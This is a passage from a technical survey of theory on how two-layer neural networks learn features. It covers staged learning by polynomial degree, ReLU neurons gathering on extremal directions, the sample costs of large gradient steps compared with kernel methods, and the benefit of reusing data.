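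The network therefore learns in two stages. First, the quadratic part turns each neuron towards the P-dimensional subspace. This takes time of about ¼ log(d/P) and hardly changes the relative sizes of the neuron's components inside the subspace. The higher-degree part then enlarges the largest component until the neuron points along a single v_k. Because this second search is over P dimensions instead of d, training needs about d·P^(L−1) examples in total, compared with about P·d^(L−1) without the quadratic part. For d = 10,000, P = 100 and L = 4, these are 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. The information exponent is 2 for any such φ, so it does not describe the second stage.

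Ren and Lee drop the network's output from the gradient for as long as the hidden layer trains, so their neurons never interact. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, published in September, keep the output and start from weight vectors of length about one. Their target is a sum of r even functions of perpendicular directions, and the network minimises the ordinary squared loss on a fixed set of examples. They prove that the order by degree survives. Up to logarithmic factors, the network fits

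- the mean of the target at a time of about 1/r,
- the quadratic part at a time of about 1,
- the parts of degree four and above at a time of about r.

The mechanism is different from growth out of small weights. In their model, the average squared length of the neurons, which they call mass, determines the mean output. While the network fits the mean, all neurons grow by nearly the same factor without turning. From then on the total mass is almost fixed, so one group of weights can grow only if another shrinks. Let β₁ be the average mass per relevant input direction and β₂ the average mass per irrelevant one. To leading order,

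dβ₁/dt = 2β₁(c + 2s₂²(1 − β₁))

dβ₂/dt = 2β₂c

where c is a common term that combines weight decay, a penalty on large weights, with the error in the mean. The common term cancels from the ratio β₂/β₁, which falls at the relative rate 4s₂²(1 − β₁). Mass therefore moves out of the irrelevant directions in a time of order log d. Weight decay helps because it keeps β₁ slightly below one, so the ratio continues to fall exponentially instead of slowing to something like 1/t. Inside the relevant subspace, the higher-degree parts then align a few well-placed neurons with the individual directions, and mass moves to them from the rest.

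This resembles what Gerbelot and Mourrat found for the quadratic part. In both cases, once the low-degree part is fitted, an average over all neurons stays fixed, and later learning has to redistribute weight without changing that average. The linearised early flow, in which neurons do not interact, correctly predicts the order in which degrees are learned but does not capture this effect.

Zhou and colleagues observed the same stages when they trained 250 neurons with plain gradient descent, using d = 100, r = 20 and 50,000 examples. The theorem requires at least d³ neurons, which is a million here, and slightly more than d³ examples. It also assumes that the step sizes of some neurons change during a short interval, and it covers only even activations and values of r between roughly the square and the cube of log d. Zhou and colleagues do not regard the bounds on width and examples as optimal.

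### What depends on Gaussian inputs and infinite data

The separation by degree depends on the input distribution. It holds for independent Gaussian coordinates and, with products of coordinates in place of Hermite polynomials, for independent random signs. Suppose a coordinate z has mean zero and variance one but a skewed distribution. The target y = z² − 1 then has E[yz] = E[z³] ≠ 0, so a linear force acts along a direction that would have information exponent 2 under Gaussian inputs. Correlated inputs can also change the order of learning, as the section on structured inputs describes.

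Lower-degree parts are also learned first when data is finite. Ben Arous and colleagues, Abbe and colleagues, and Ren and Lee prove their results for training on one fresh example or small batch at a time, and Zhou and colleagues prove theirs for a fixed data set. But population flow, which uses exact averages over infinitely many examples, greatly understates how much harder high degrees are to learn from finite data. For d = 1,000, a cubic target takes about 10 times as long as a linear one under population flow, but needs about 1,000 times as many examples in single-pass training.

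The precise times for a fast output layer require the strongest idealisation, since they assume infinite width as well as exact averages. Gerbelot and Mourrat point out that the existing error bounds justify this description over the relevant times only if the width and the input dimension grow exponentially with 1/ε. In simulations by Berthier and colleagues at ε = 10⁻³, however, the loss of a network with only 50 neurons stayed close to the prediction throughout training.

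## ReLU networks: neurons gather on a few directions

The ReLU has no Taylor series at zero, so the expansion in u and C does not apply. But multiplying w by a positive number multiplies the neuron's output by the same number, which allows a different simplification. While the network's output is close to zero, each neuron's direction follows an equation that does not contain the neuron's size.

### A flow on directions

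Take n training examples with inputs x_k and labels y_k. With the residual replaced by the label, the training equations for one ReLU neuron are

ẇ = a D(w)

ȧ = w·D(w)

where D(w) is 1/n times the sum of y_k x_k over the examples with w·x_k > 0. For a smooth activation, the leading force c₁E[yx] is the same for every neuron. Here the force depends on which inputs activate the neuron, and so on the direction of w but not on its length.

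Write ŵ for the direction w/|w| and s for the sign of a. If |a| = |w| at the start, balancedness keeps them equal and s never changes. The equations then split into

d(log|w|)/dt = s ŵ·D(ŵ)

dŵ/dt = s [D(ŵ) − (ŵ·D(ŵ)) ŵ].

Neither right-hand side contains |w|, so a neuron of size 10⁻³ and one of size 10⁻⁶ turn along the same path at the same speed.

The planes w·x_k = 0 cut the space of weight vectors into cones, and inside each cone D is constant. A neuron with positive a (a positive neuron) turns towards D. The angle θ between w and D shrinks at the rate |D| sin θ. The part of w perpendicular to D does not change, so |w| is proportional to 1/sin θ. For example, turning from 71° to 5° makes w about 11 times longer.

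Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, used this flow to explain why neurons collect at a finite set of directions. The function

G(ŵ) = ŵ·D(ŵ),

which is the average of y_k max(0, ŵ·x_k), is continuous across the cone boundaries, because an input contributes nothing at the moment it switches on or off. Positive neurons always move uphill on G and negative neurons always move downhill. A positive neuron can settle inside a cone only at the direction of D, and only if that direction lies in the same cone. Otherwise it crosses into the next cone, or slides along a boundary if the forces on both sides push it back. There are finitely many cones and G keeps rising, so the neuron eventually stops changing cones. It then either converges to one of the directions where G has a local maximum, called extremal vectors, or ends in a cone where no input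 activates it. In that case it is dead and never moves again.

In d dimensions there are at most about n^d cones, each with at most one extremal vector, and usually far fewer cones have one. A neuron aligned with its extremal vector grows at the rate |D|, so its escape time is about log(1/α)/|D| and the group with the longest D becomes large first. Maennel and colleagues conclude that, as α goes to zero, a network of any width can only converge to one of finitely many functions, which the training data determine. (The last part of their proof is informal.)

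Their experiments partly support this idealisation. When they trained 200 neurons on five points in a zigzag, small initial weights usually gave straight lines between the points, while larger ones gave an arbitrary-looking curve. On data from a W-shaped function, the neurons' kinks gathered at the corners of the W, so the complexity of the learned function depended on the target rather than the number of examples. They also imitated vanishing initial weights by adding neurons one at a time. This gave about the same test accuracy as ordinary training on large subsets of MNIST, but clearly lower accuracy on small subsets.

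### Three points in the plane

Boursier and Flammarion use the inputs (−0.75, 1), (−0.5, 1) and (0.125, 1) in an experiment, with labels 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The constant second coordinate acts as a bias, so the task is to fit a function of one variable to three data points. A neuron is active on an input if the angle between its weight vector and the input is less than 90°. This divides the plane of weight vectors into six cones, and all neurons in a cone are active on the same inputs. Directions are given as angles anticlockwise from the first axis.

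| Angle of the neuron | Active on points | Angle of D | What a positive neuron does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37° to 173° | 1, 2, 3 | 111° | converges to 111° |
| 173° to 207° | 1, 2 | 126° | turns until point 3 switches on |
| 207° to 217° | 1 | 127° | turns until point 2 switches on |
| 217° to 353° | none | no force | never moves |
| 353° to 27° | 3 | 83° | turns until point 2 switches on |
| 27° to 37° | 2, 3 | 87° | turns until point 1 switches on |

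Only the cone from 37° to 173° contains its own force direction. If the starting directions are random, 38% of the positive neurons are dead from the start, and all the others end up at 111°. The negative neurons turn the opposite way, shrink, and finish in the dead cone, which leaves only one useful direction however wide the network is. Negative neurons that start very close to 111° take a long time to leave that direction.

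The neurons align faster than they grow. In the large cone, |D| is 0.715. A positive neuron that starts at 40° with length 0.001 comes within 5° of the extremal vector at about t = 3.9, when its length is still only 0.011. At that rate it would reach length one at about t = 10. As in linear networks, the directions settle while the loss is flat.

Boursier and Flammarion prove a general version of this for small but finite initial weights. For almost any data set, by a time proportional to log(1/α), every neuron that starts with |a| ≥ |w| is either dead or aligned with an extremal vector, while all the weights are still small. The remaining alignment error shrinks as a power of α. The theorem excludes a small fraction of neurons that start pointing almost exactly against their force, because these can take arbitrarily long to turn. For the same reason, it requires G to have no saddle points,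 which is always true in two dimensions. α must be below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the width, so the result also covers infinitely wide networks. For general data, it is unknown how this threshold changes with the number of examples or the input dimension.

### When gathering prevents a fit

Once the positive neurons share a direction and are active on all three points, they act as one linear function of the input. As they grow, they turn from 111° to about 96° and settle on the best linear fit. This fit predicts 0.69, 0.67 and 0.64 for the labels 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which leaves 28% of the initial loss. Two neurons could fit the data exactly, with one active only on point 1 and the other only on points 2 and 3.

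Training cannot move the network from the linear fit to this solution. The residuals at the linear fit are 0.41, −0.57 and 0.16. A small positive neuron in any of the four cones with one or two active points would grow and lower the loss, but no positive neurons are left there. Negative neurons in these cones would raise the loss, so any that remain shrink. In the fully active cone the force is zero, because the residuals of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the inputs. Boursier and Flammarion trained 200,000 neurons on these points for two million steps, and the network stayed at the linear fit.

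They prove the failure for a range of three-point datasets, with inputs near (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and labels near 1, 0 and 1. If the initial scale is below a threshold that does not depend on the width, training converges to the linear fit even with infinitely many neurons. This is consistent with earlier proofs that infinitely wide networks reach zero loss, because those proofs require either a differentiable activation or infinitely many data points. Either condition ensures that some neurons always point in every direction, and early alignment destroys that property here.

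Maennel and colleagues had already noticed that if all labels are positive and all inputs lie within distance one of the origin (not counting the constant coordinate), there is only one extremal vector, so the network can do no more than a single neuron. They argued that initial weights of realistic size shorten the aligning phase and leave some small neurons in the other cones, where they can grow later.

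The failure also depends on the initialization and the activation function. If some neurons start with |a| < |w|, their output weights can change sign during alignment. Positive neurons then remain in all directions, and a wide enough network fits the three points. Leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs, also avoid this particular failure in very wide networks, because neurons in the dead cone still respond to the data and some of them turn very slowly.

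However, neither change is likely to solve the problem in general. Boursier and Flammarion also trained a network on 40 points from a teacher network with eight neurons, drawing the two layers' weights independently, as is common in practice. The trained network was equivalent to one with five neurons. It missed two small bumps in the target because no neurons were left in the corresponding narrow cones, but it still looked like the best possible fit with five neurons. They suggest that such solutions may generalise well even though they fail to fit the training data, and that a moderate initial scale may be the best compromise.

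### Orthogonal inputs keep the neurons apart

If the inputs are orthogonal, a small network can fit all of them. Moving w along one input then does not change its inner product with the others, so a neuron never becomes active on an input where it started inactive. A positive neuron also becomes inactive on the negatively labelled inputs where it was active. It ends up aligned with the sum of y_k x_k over the positively labelled inputs on which it was initially active. The same holds for negative neurons with the signs reversed.

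An example can be fitted only if some neuron starts out active on it and has an output weight of the same sign as its label. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability 1/4, so the chance that all m neurons miss a given example is (3/4)^m. The chance that they miss any of the n examples is at most

n (3/4)^m.

For 1,000 examples, 41 neurons bring this below 1%. The required width grows only as log n.

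*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proves that a width of order log n is enough, even when the inputs are only approximately orthogonal, as random inputs in high dimensions are. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) recovers the result for exactly orthogonal inputs in the limit of vanishing initial weights, where the neurons become large one at a time. It also shows that, for bounded labels, the sum of the squared weights is within a constant factor of the smallest possible for an exact fit, although reaching that minimum takes a width of about 2^n.

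The two results differ because the inputs have different geometry. In the three-point example, every pair of inputs has a positive inner product, so the pull of one point also switches neurons on for the others, and all positive neurons end up with the same active set. Orthogonal inputs don't have this effect on each other, so the random differences between neurons remain. With 1,000 examples of mixed sign, 41 random neurons will almost certainly all head in different directions instead of gathering.

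Examples can be exactly orthogonal only if there are at least as many dimensions as examples, and many real data sets have fewer dimensions than that. Boursier and Flammarion expect failures to be common in low dimensions because they conjecture that, for typical structured data, the number of extremal vectors does not grow with the number of examples.

### How long alignment takes

For classification, there is an explicit bound on the alignment time under a different assumption about the data. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, assume that any two inputs with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels have a negative one. Let μ be the smallest absolute cosine between any two inputs. They prove that every neuron is active on exactly one class, or dead, by a time of order

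log n / √μ.

(They sum the loss over the examples instead of averaging it, so their unit of time is n times as long as the one used above.)

The proof tracks the set of inputs on which a neuron is active. Under the assumption, a positive neuron never loses a positively labelled input and never regains a negatively labelled one, so its active set changes at most n times. With j active inputs, the next change comes within a time of order 1/(j√μ), because more active inputs exert a stronger force. In the slowest case, the neuron starts active on all the negatively labelled inputs, loses them one by one, and then gains the positively labelled ones. Summing 1/j over these steps gives the factor log n.

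The alignment must finish before the output stops being small, which limits the initial scale. The linearised early flow lasts for a time of about (1/n) log(1/(α√m)), where m is the width, so α has to be below about

exp(−(n/√μ) log n) / √m.

If we ignore constants, 100 examples with μ = 0.1 would require initial weights of about 10⁻⁶³², far smaller than a computer's standard number formats can represent.

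In practice, the initial weights can be much larger than the theory requires. Min and colleagues trained 50 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, with initial weights of about 10⁻⁶ and without balancing the layers. They first subtracted the average image, so that most pairs of images had inner products of the right sign. The neurons were well aligned with the two classes after about 2,000 steps, and the loss began to fall after about 3,000. The alignment then weakened, which they attribute to the pairs whose inner products had the wrong sign. The test confirms that the neurons align before the loss falls, but it is an easy test because centring the images makes the two classes point in nearly opposite directions.

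### Predicting each neuron's share

When several neurons gather in one direction, they can compute the same function together with different individual contributions, and the initial weights determine how much each neuron contributes. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a linear target y = βv·x, where v is a unit vector, β is positive and the inputs are Gaussian.

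For this target, the force D is the same in every cone. Replacing x with −x leaves yx unchanged, so the inputs on either side of any plane through the origin contribute equally to E[yx] = βv. A neuron is active on only one side, so D = βv/2. Positive neurons therefore turn towards v and negative neurons towards −v.

Let b be the component of w along v for a positive neuron, or along −v for a negative one. As with the linear term for smooth activations, |a| and b reinforce each other, and only their sum grows. All neurons have the same growth rate, so the differences in their starting values persist. A neuron's share of the total |a||w| among neurons of its sign is proportional to

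(|a(0)| + b(0))².

For example, if two positive neurons both start with |a| = |w| = α, one at 60° to v and the other at 90°, their sums are 1.5α and α, so the first neuron's share ends up 2.25 times the second's. Once aligned, neurons of the same sign keep growing at nearly the same relative rate, so the shares barely change while the network fits the target.

Tsikouras and colleagues tested the formula with 20 input dimensions and widths of 4, 16 and 64, running 20 trials at each width. They trained both layters with SGD on one example at a time, and every neuron started with the same value of |a||w|. At every width, the logarithms of the predicted and observed shares correlated at 0.948 or higher, and the median error was at most about 9%.

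With four or more neurons, infinitely many exact fits have neurons pointing away from ±v, so minimizing the loss does not require alignment. Training that started at one of these fits would stay there. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that SGD from small initial weights brings every neuron close to v or −v. The proof requires every neuron to start within 120° of the direction it has to reach, and the initial |a||w| to be proportional to the fourth power of the final error.

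A linear target with Gaussian inputs is also an unusually simple case, because the same force acts on every neuron throughout alignment. In the three-point example, a neuron's growth rate changes whenever it enters a new cone, so predicting its share would require following its whole path. Tsikouras and colleagues leave richer targets as an open problem.

### Other homogeneous networks

A two-layer ReLU network is homogeneous of order 2, so doubling all its weights multiplies its output by 2². With the squared activation σ(z) = z², or the squared ReLU, the order is 3. Kumar and Haupt study homogeneous networks, including deep ones, where the neural correlation function plays the role of G for the full weight vector. Either the direction of this vector converges to a critical point of the function on the unit sphere, or the weights shrink towards zero, as the negative neurons do in the three-point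 example.

Halving the initial weights doesn't change how long a ReLU neuron takes to turn, whereas for order 3 it doubles the time the weights take to align.

The direction in which the weights leave the origin also determines what happens next. Kumar and Haupt prove, under some conditions on the critical point, that the network follows nearly the same path to the next saddle point as one that starts exactly along the limiting direction. For feed-forward networks, they also give conditions under which weights that are zero in the limiting direction stay close to zero until that saddle point. They illustrate this by training a network of 50 neurons with the squared activation to imitate a teacher network with two neurons. Just before the loss first fell, only a few neurons had noticeable weights. The pattern was unchanged 5,000 steps later, when the loss had reached its next plateau. The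 theorems exclude the ReLU, but their experiments suggest that some of the results also hold for ReLU networks.

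## A few large gradient steps and the gain over kernel methods

Researchers also study the opposite extreme from gradient flow, in which they train the hidden weights for only one or two very large steps while keeping the output weights fixed. They then fit the output weights to the labels using ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. This procedure separates finding features from using them, so researchers can calculate how much the features lower the test error and compare the network with a kernel method.

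### The first step is close to rank one

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analyse the first step for standard Gaussian inputs when the number of examples n, the input dimension d and the number of neurons m all grow in proportion. The hidden weight vectors start in random directions with length about one. The output weights a_i have size about 1/√m, and a further factor of 1/√m in front of the sum keeps the initial output close to zero. The residual is then nearly equal to the label, and a step of size η changes the weights of neuron i by

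η a_i · (1/n) Σ_k y_k σ'(w_i·x_k) x_k.

In the small-time expansion, w·x was tiny and σ' could be replaced by its value at zero. Here w·x is of order one, so Ba and colleagues split σ' into its average slope μ₁ = E[σ'(z)], for a standard Gaussian z, and a remainder. The average slope moves neuron i by ημ₁a_i û, where

û = (1/n) Σ_k y_k x_k

is the sample estimate of E[yx]. Every neuron moves along the same vector û, by an amount proportional to its own output weight, so this part of the update to the weight matrix has rank one. The remainder differs from neuron to neuron. Measured by its largest singular value, it is smaller than the rank-one part by a factor of about 1/√n, up to logarithms.

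The new direction can still be hard to detect among the random initial weights, whose singular values reach 1 + √(m/d). The rank-one update has a single singular value, θ = ημ₁|û|. Ba and colleagues prove that if θ exceeds (m/d)^(1/4), one singular value of the updated matrix separates from the rest, and its singular vector overlaps with E[yx]. Below that threshold, the leading singular vector has no overlap with E[yx] in the limit. Random matrix theorists call this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

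When m = d, their formula for the squared overlap simplifies to

(|E[yx]|² / |û|²) · (1 − 1/θ²), with |û|² ≈ |E[yx]|² + E[y²]·d/n.

The first factor depends on the amount of data and the second on the step size. For a tanh network, μ₁ is about 0.61. Suppose the labels have variance one, half of it from the linear part of the target, and n = 4d. The direction then emerges at about η = 1.9. The overlap is 0.25 at η = 2 and 0.72 at η = 4, but no step size can raise it above 0.82 without more data.

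### Test error after small and large steps

With η of order one, each neuron moves by only about 1/√m of its length, but the update can still be the largest feature of the weight matrix. With η of order √m, each neuron moves by an amount comparable to its length. Ba and colleagues find very different test errors in the two cases.

The baseline is kernel ridge regression, which can learn only the linear part of the target when n is proportional to d. This holds for the usual kernels that treat all input directions alike, and for the network's random features and tangent kernel at initialisation. The test error is therefore at least the variance of the target's nonlinear part.

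For single-index targets, a step of order one improves on the initial random features whenever the target and the activation both have a linear part. The gain vanishes when the network is much wider than the input dimension, and the error never falls below that of the best linear model. The neurons have moved so little that, in the regression, each still behaves like a linear function of the input plus independent noise. Ba and colleagues prove this for odd activations and any fixed number of such steps.

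A step of order √m can exceed the limit. If the target is y = g(v·x) for a unit vector v, then after the step, and with enough data, the input to neuron i is roughly κ_i(v·x) plus a random part from its initial weights, where κ_i is proportional to a_i. Averaging many neurons with similar κ removes the randomness and leaves a smooth function of v·x alone. If both g and σ are the error function erf, the average is erf(κ(v·x)/√3), which equals the target when κ = √3. The step size doesn't need fine tuning, because the random output weights give the neurons different values of κ.

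For this pair of functions, Ba and colleagues prove that the test error is at most of order d/n. If both functions are tanh, the error also falls below the kernel limit. The absolute gain is small in the erf example because a linear model already explains 91% of the target's variance. Ba and colleagues also stress that the separation depends on the pair of functions and that most targets probably need more than one step.

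For a linear network, even finding the right direction may not help. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, study infinitely wide linear networks of any depth. One gradient step adds a rank-one term, built from the labels, to the feature kernel of every layer, and the term is larger in deeper layers. Ridge regression with the new kernel gives the same predictions as before, multiplied by a constant of at least one. The constant undoes some of the shrinkage from the ridge penalty but also amplifies noise. With uncorrelated inputs, no choice of step size and penalty beats well-tuned ridge regression on the original inputs. The trained network has an advantage when the inputs vary strongly along one direction and the target depends on that direction. These findings fit Ba and colleagues' result that the gain from a small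 step disappears in very wide networks.

### Why learned directions save data

The clearest gain over kernels comes from targets of high degree. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, consider polynomials of degree p that depend on only r of the d input dimensions. They assume that the average matrix of second derivatives, H = E[∇²y], has rank r, so every relevant direction appears in the quadratic part of the target. For Gaussian inputs, H equals E[y(xxᵀ − I)], the same matrix that gave the direction of a purely quadratic target.

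They first subtract the mean and the best linear fit from the labels, which removes the pull along E[yx]. For a ReLU neuron, the leading part of the first gradient is then proportional to

a_i H w_i.

The weight decay is chosen to cancel the initial weights exactly, so after the step each weight vector is a multiple of Hw_i plus small errors. The vector Hw_i lies in the r-dimensional space of relevant directions.

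The signal in the gradient, Hw_i, has length about 1/√d because w_i starts in a random direction. Averaging over n examples leaves a random error of length about √(d/n), so the signal exceeds the error only if n is larger than about d². By the same reasoning, the linear part needs about d examples and a part of degree k needs about d^k.

Ridge regression then only has to fit a polynomial in r variables, which has about r^p coefficients. Damian and colleagues prove that the whole procedure works with about

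d²r + d·r^p

examples, ignoring logarithms and the condition number of H. Using fresh data for the second stage reduces the last term to r^p. Standard kernel methods need about d^p, because they treat all directions alike and have to fit a polynomial in d variables. For d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 4, the two counts are about two million and a trillion.

Early features improve generalisation because the gradient step uses the quadratic part of the target to find the relevant directions. The step does not fit the high-degree part, but that part becomes easy to fit once the directions are known. The same features also help with a second target that depends on the same directions, since refitting the output weights then takes about r^p new examples, regardless of d.

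Damian and colleagues tested this on a target with equal quadratic and quartic parts along one direction, using d = 10 and networks of 100 and 1,000 neurons. The one-step procedure reached nearly zero excess error. Random features and the tangent kernel learned only the quadratic part, so their error stopped falling at half the target's variance. The curves follow the predicted pattern, though ten dimensions is a small test.

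The rank condition on H is essential. H is zero when the target is a single Hermite polynomial of high degree p. Damian and colleagues prove a lower bound for any method that uses the data only through noisy averages of the label times a function of the input. If the noise is treated as sampling error, the bound suggests that such methods need at least d^(p/2) examples, although this step is heuristic.

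Kernel methods can also do worse than networks when the inputs are not Gaussian. Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, build inputs from a dictionary of patterns, of which k determine the label. Gradient descent learns the task with a network of polynomial size, whereas a linear model on fixed features needs a number of features exponential in k. This advantage depends on the input distribution as well as the target. If all patterns instead appear independently with probability one half, a broad class of efficient algorithms, including minibatch gradient descent, cannot learn the task.

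### What further steps add

Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, prove that one gradient step on about d examples can find only the direction E[yx], however many directions the target depends on. They also generalise the sample counts of Damian and colleagues. If ℓ is the lowest non-constant degree in the target, a single step needs about d^ℓ examples. With substantially fewer, the neurons stay almost uncorrelated with the relevant directions.

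Learning a single direction can still help a network fit terms that also involve other directions. Dandi and colleagues compared the targets x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂x₃ at d = 256. One gradient step finds only x₁ in both cases. The step brought the error far below that of random features for the first target, but not for the second. It helped with the first because x₁x₂ is linear in x₂ once x₁ is known, and the random part of the weights can fit linear functions.

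A second step can find new directions with only about d more examples. After the first step, each neuron's weights contain a multiple of û. In the small-time expansion, this component adds a term proportional to Cû to the next update, where C = E[yxxᵀ] is the second label-weighted moment. Two target functions used by Dandi and colleagues show when this helps.

- For y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁² − x₂², the first direction is (1, 1). The diagonal of C is (2, −2), so Cû points along (1, −1) and the second step completes the plane.
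- For y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁² + x₂², C treats both coordinates alike, so Cû points along (1, 1) again. The direction (1, −1) remains hidden after any fixed number of steps.

In general, Dandi and colleagues prove that each step on fresh data adds the directions in which the target has a linear part once the directions already found are held fixed. This is the staircase from the section on Gaussian inputs, but without a preferred set of coordinates. One step can add several directions. For y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + (x₁² − 1)x₃, the slope along x₂ is x₁ and the slope along x₃ is x₁² − 1. These slopes vary differently with x₁, so the second step finds both directions.

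The following table gives the number of examples needed to find the relevant directions, ignoring constants. The first three rows are for single-index targets.

| Target | SGD, one example at a time | One large step | Several large steps with about d fresh examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest degree 1 | d | d | d, in one step |
| Lowest degree 2 | d log d | d² | d log d, in about log d steps |
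| Lowest degree ℓ > 2 | d^(ℓ−1) | d^ℓ | d^(ℓ−1), in about d^(ℓ−2) steps |
| Staircase | d | at least d² | d, in a fixed number of steps |

Dandi and colleagues describe the multi-step entries in the second and third rows as educated guesses, because their proofs cover only a fixed number of steps. A single large step uses the most data, but many machines can compute the average over that data in parallel.

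Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, work out the second step for networks whose width is proportional to d. They replace the residual with the label and use step sizes m^α₁ and m^α₂, with both exponents below ½. The second gradient contains the directions

(1/n) Σ_j y_j (û·x_j)^k x_j, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The case k = 0 is another estimate of E[yx], and k = 1 is the vector Cû from above. The k-th term changes the weight matrix by an amount of order m^(α₂ − k(½ − α₁)), so it stands out from the random weights only if k is at most α₂/(½ − α₁). For example, if α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4, k can be at most 2. If α₁ + α₂ is below ½, the second step adds nothing new, and two steps on the same batch are equivalent to one step of the combined size.

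### Why it helps to see the same example twice

The powers of û·x have a different effect when both steps use the same batch. For example k in that batch,

û·x_k = (1/n) Σ_j y_j x_j·x_k ≈ (d/n) y_k + noise,

because the term with j = k contains |x_k|², which is about d. The first step therefore leaves a trace of each example's own label in every neuron's response to that example. In the second step, the slope σ' depends on this response, so the gradient contains powers of the label.

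For example, the target y = He₃(v·x) has no linear part, so E[yx] = 0 and û is entirely sampling noise. But y³ has a linear part, since E[y³(v·x)] = 324. On a reused batch, the k = 2 term has an overlap of 324(d/n)² with v. On a fresh batch, û·x gives no information about the label and the overlap is zero.

Moniri and Hassani confirmed this with a tanh network, using n = 40,000, d = 14,000 and m = 20,000. After two steps on the same batch, the second singular vector of the weight matrix aligned with v, but no singular vector did when the second step used fresh data. When the target is a sum of functions that each depend on a single direction, they prove that a second step on a fresh batch never reveals a direction whose function has no linear part.

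The information exponent does not describe training with reused data, because it allows only the label itself. The generative exponent also allows any transformation T of the label. For a single-index target, it is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 for which

E[T(y) h_k(v·x)] ≠ 0

for some function T, where h_k is the normalised Hermite polynomial of degree k. It can never exceed the information exponent, since T(y) = y is one of the choices. For He₃, the information exponent is 3 but the generative exponent is 1. For y = (v·x)², both are 2, because every function of y is even in v·x and so has no linear part.

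Single-pass training needs about d² examples for He₃, whereas Moniri and Hassani's experiment used fewer than 3d. This is consistent with the lower bound of Damian and colleagues, which covers only averages that are linear in the label. Reusing data requires a large enough first step. Otherwise, the trace of the label has too little effect on σ'. In Moniri and Hassani's setting, α₂/(½ − α₁) must be at least 2 for He₃.

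### Directions that a few steps cannot find

Montanari and Wang study the case where reuse is not enough. They call a direction hard if the input's average component along it is zero even given the label and the input's components along the other relevant directions. For a single-index target, this means the generative exponent is at least 2. If the label y is a symmetric function of x₁ and x₂, the direction (1, −1) is hard, because swapping the two coordinates reverses it without changing y. For typical functions of this kind, (1, 1) is easy.

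They train the hidden layer on a fixed set of n examples, with n proportional to d. In the limit of large d, the weights remain orthogonal to all hard directions after any constant number of steps. The network first learns the easy directions, and the gradient along the hard ones becomes negligible, so further progress depends on the curvature of the loss. For a single neuron, the matrix of second derivatives is a weighted average of xxᵀ over the training examples, like the estimate of C, but with weights that depend on both the label and the neuron's current response. When n/d exceeds a threshold, this matrix has a negative eigenvalue separate from the rest, whose eigenvector overlaps with a hard direction. The loss then curves downwards along that eigenvector, and a small initial overlap can grow exponentially. Since the overlap starts at about 1/√d, growing to constant size takes a number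 of steps proportional to log d.

For y = (v·x)² and one neuron with the smooth activation GeLU, Montanari and Wang predict a threshold of n/d ≈ 6.0 for finding v. The best known spectral method, which takes the leading eigenvector of a matrix with well-chosen weights, needs only n/d > ½. For d = 1,000, these thresholds are about 6,000 and 500 examples. The network's threshold is higher because the matrix weights that result from training are not the best ones for finding v. In simulations with up to 4,000 dimensions, the success rate of gradient descent from random weights rose near the predicted threshold. Starting from the spectral method's estimate reduced the required data about fivefold.

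Above the threshold, the network can fit part of the training data long before it finds v, so the test error falls late. The delay grows as n/d approaches the threshold from above, because the negative eigenvalue separates less clearly from the others. Montanari and Wang prove where the eigenvalue appears, for one neuron and for very wide networks. They support the claim that gradient descent then follows the corresponding eigenvector only with a heuristic argument and simulations.

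### Weights that grow outside the target's directions

Training also changes the part of each weight vector that is orthogonal to all the target's directions. In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan (2026) show that this change can raise the test error. They train both layers on one fresh example at a time, with width proportional to d.

Each update moves the neurons' weights along the irrelevant part of the current input, which points in a random direction. The sizes of these moves are correlated across neurons, because all neurons share the same error and each move also depends on the neuron's output weight and slope. Over many examples, the irrelevant parts of different neurons' weights therefore become correlated. Averaging the neurons' outputs cancels most of the random differences between them but not the shared component, which adds variance to the predictions.

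In a network with 1,000 neurons and 1,000 input dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of the inner-product matrix of these irrelevant weights rose from at most about 4 at the start to 63 after 2,000 training steps. Per neuron, this shared component was only 5.5% of the average squared length of the irrelevant weights, but it was 40% as large as the average squared weight along the target direction. Its share stayed nearly constant as the dimension grew, so it is not a side effect of the network's small size.

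Demir and Doğan then froze the directions of the irrelevant weights and trained everything else. In a ReLU network with d = 300, this gave a lower test error than ordinary SGD, which ended up better than taking one large step and then fitting the output weights. SGD learned the target direction at about the same speed with and without freezing, so faster feature learning cannot explain the gain. However, the comparison does not isolate the shared component, because freezing also stopped the irrelevant weights from growing in length. Their proofs require smooth activations, and the result on variance applies to an approximation of the network. Freezing these directions also requires knowing the target's directions beforehand, so the experiment is a diagnostic and cannot be used directly as a training method. Demir and Doğan add that the frozen weights might carry useful information if the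 task later changed.

### Where large steps depart from gradient flow

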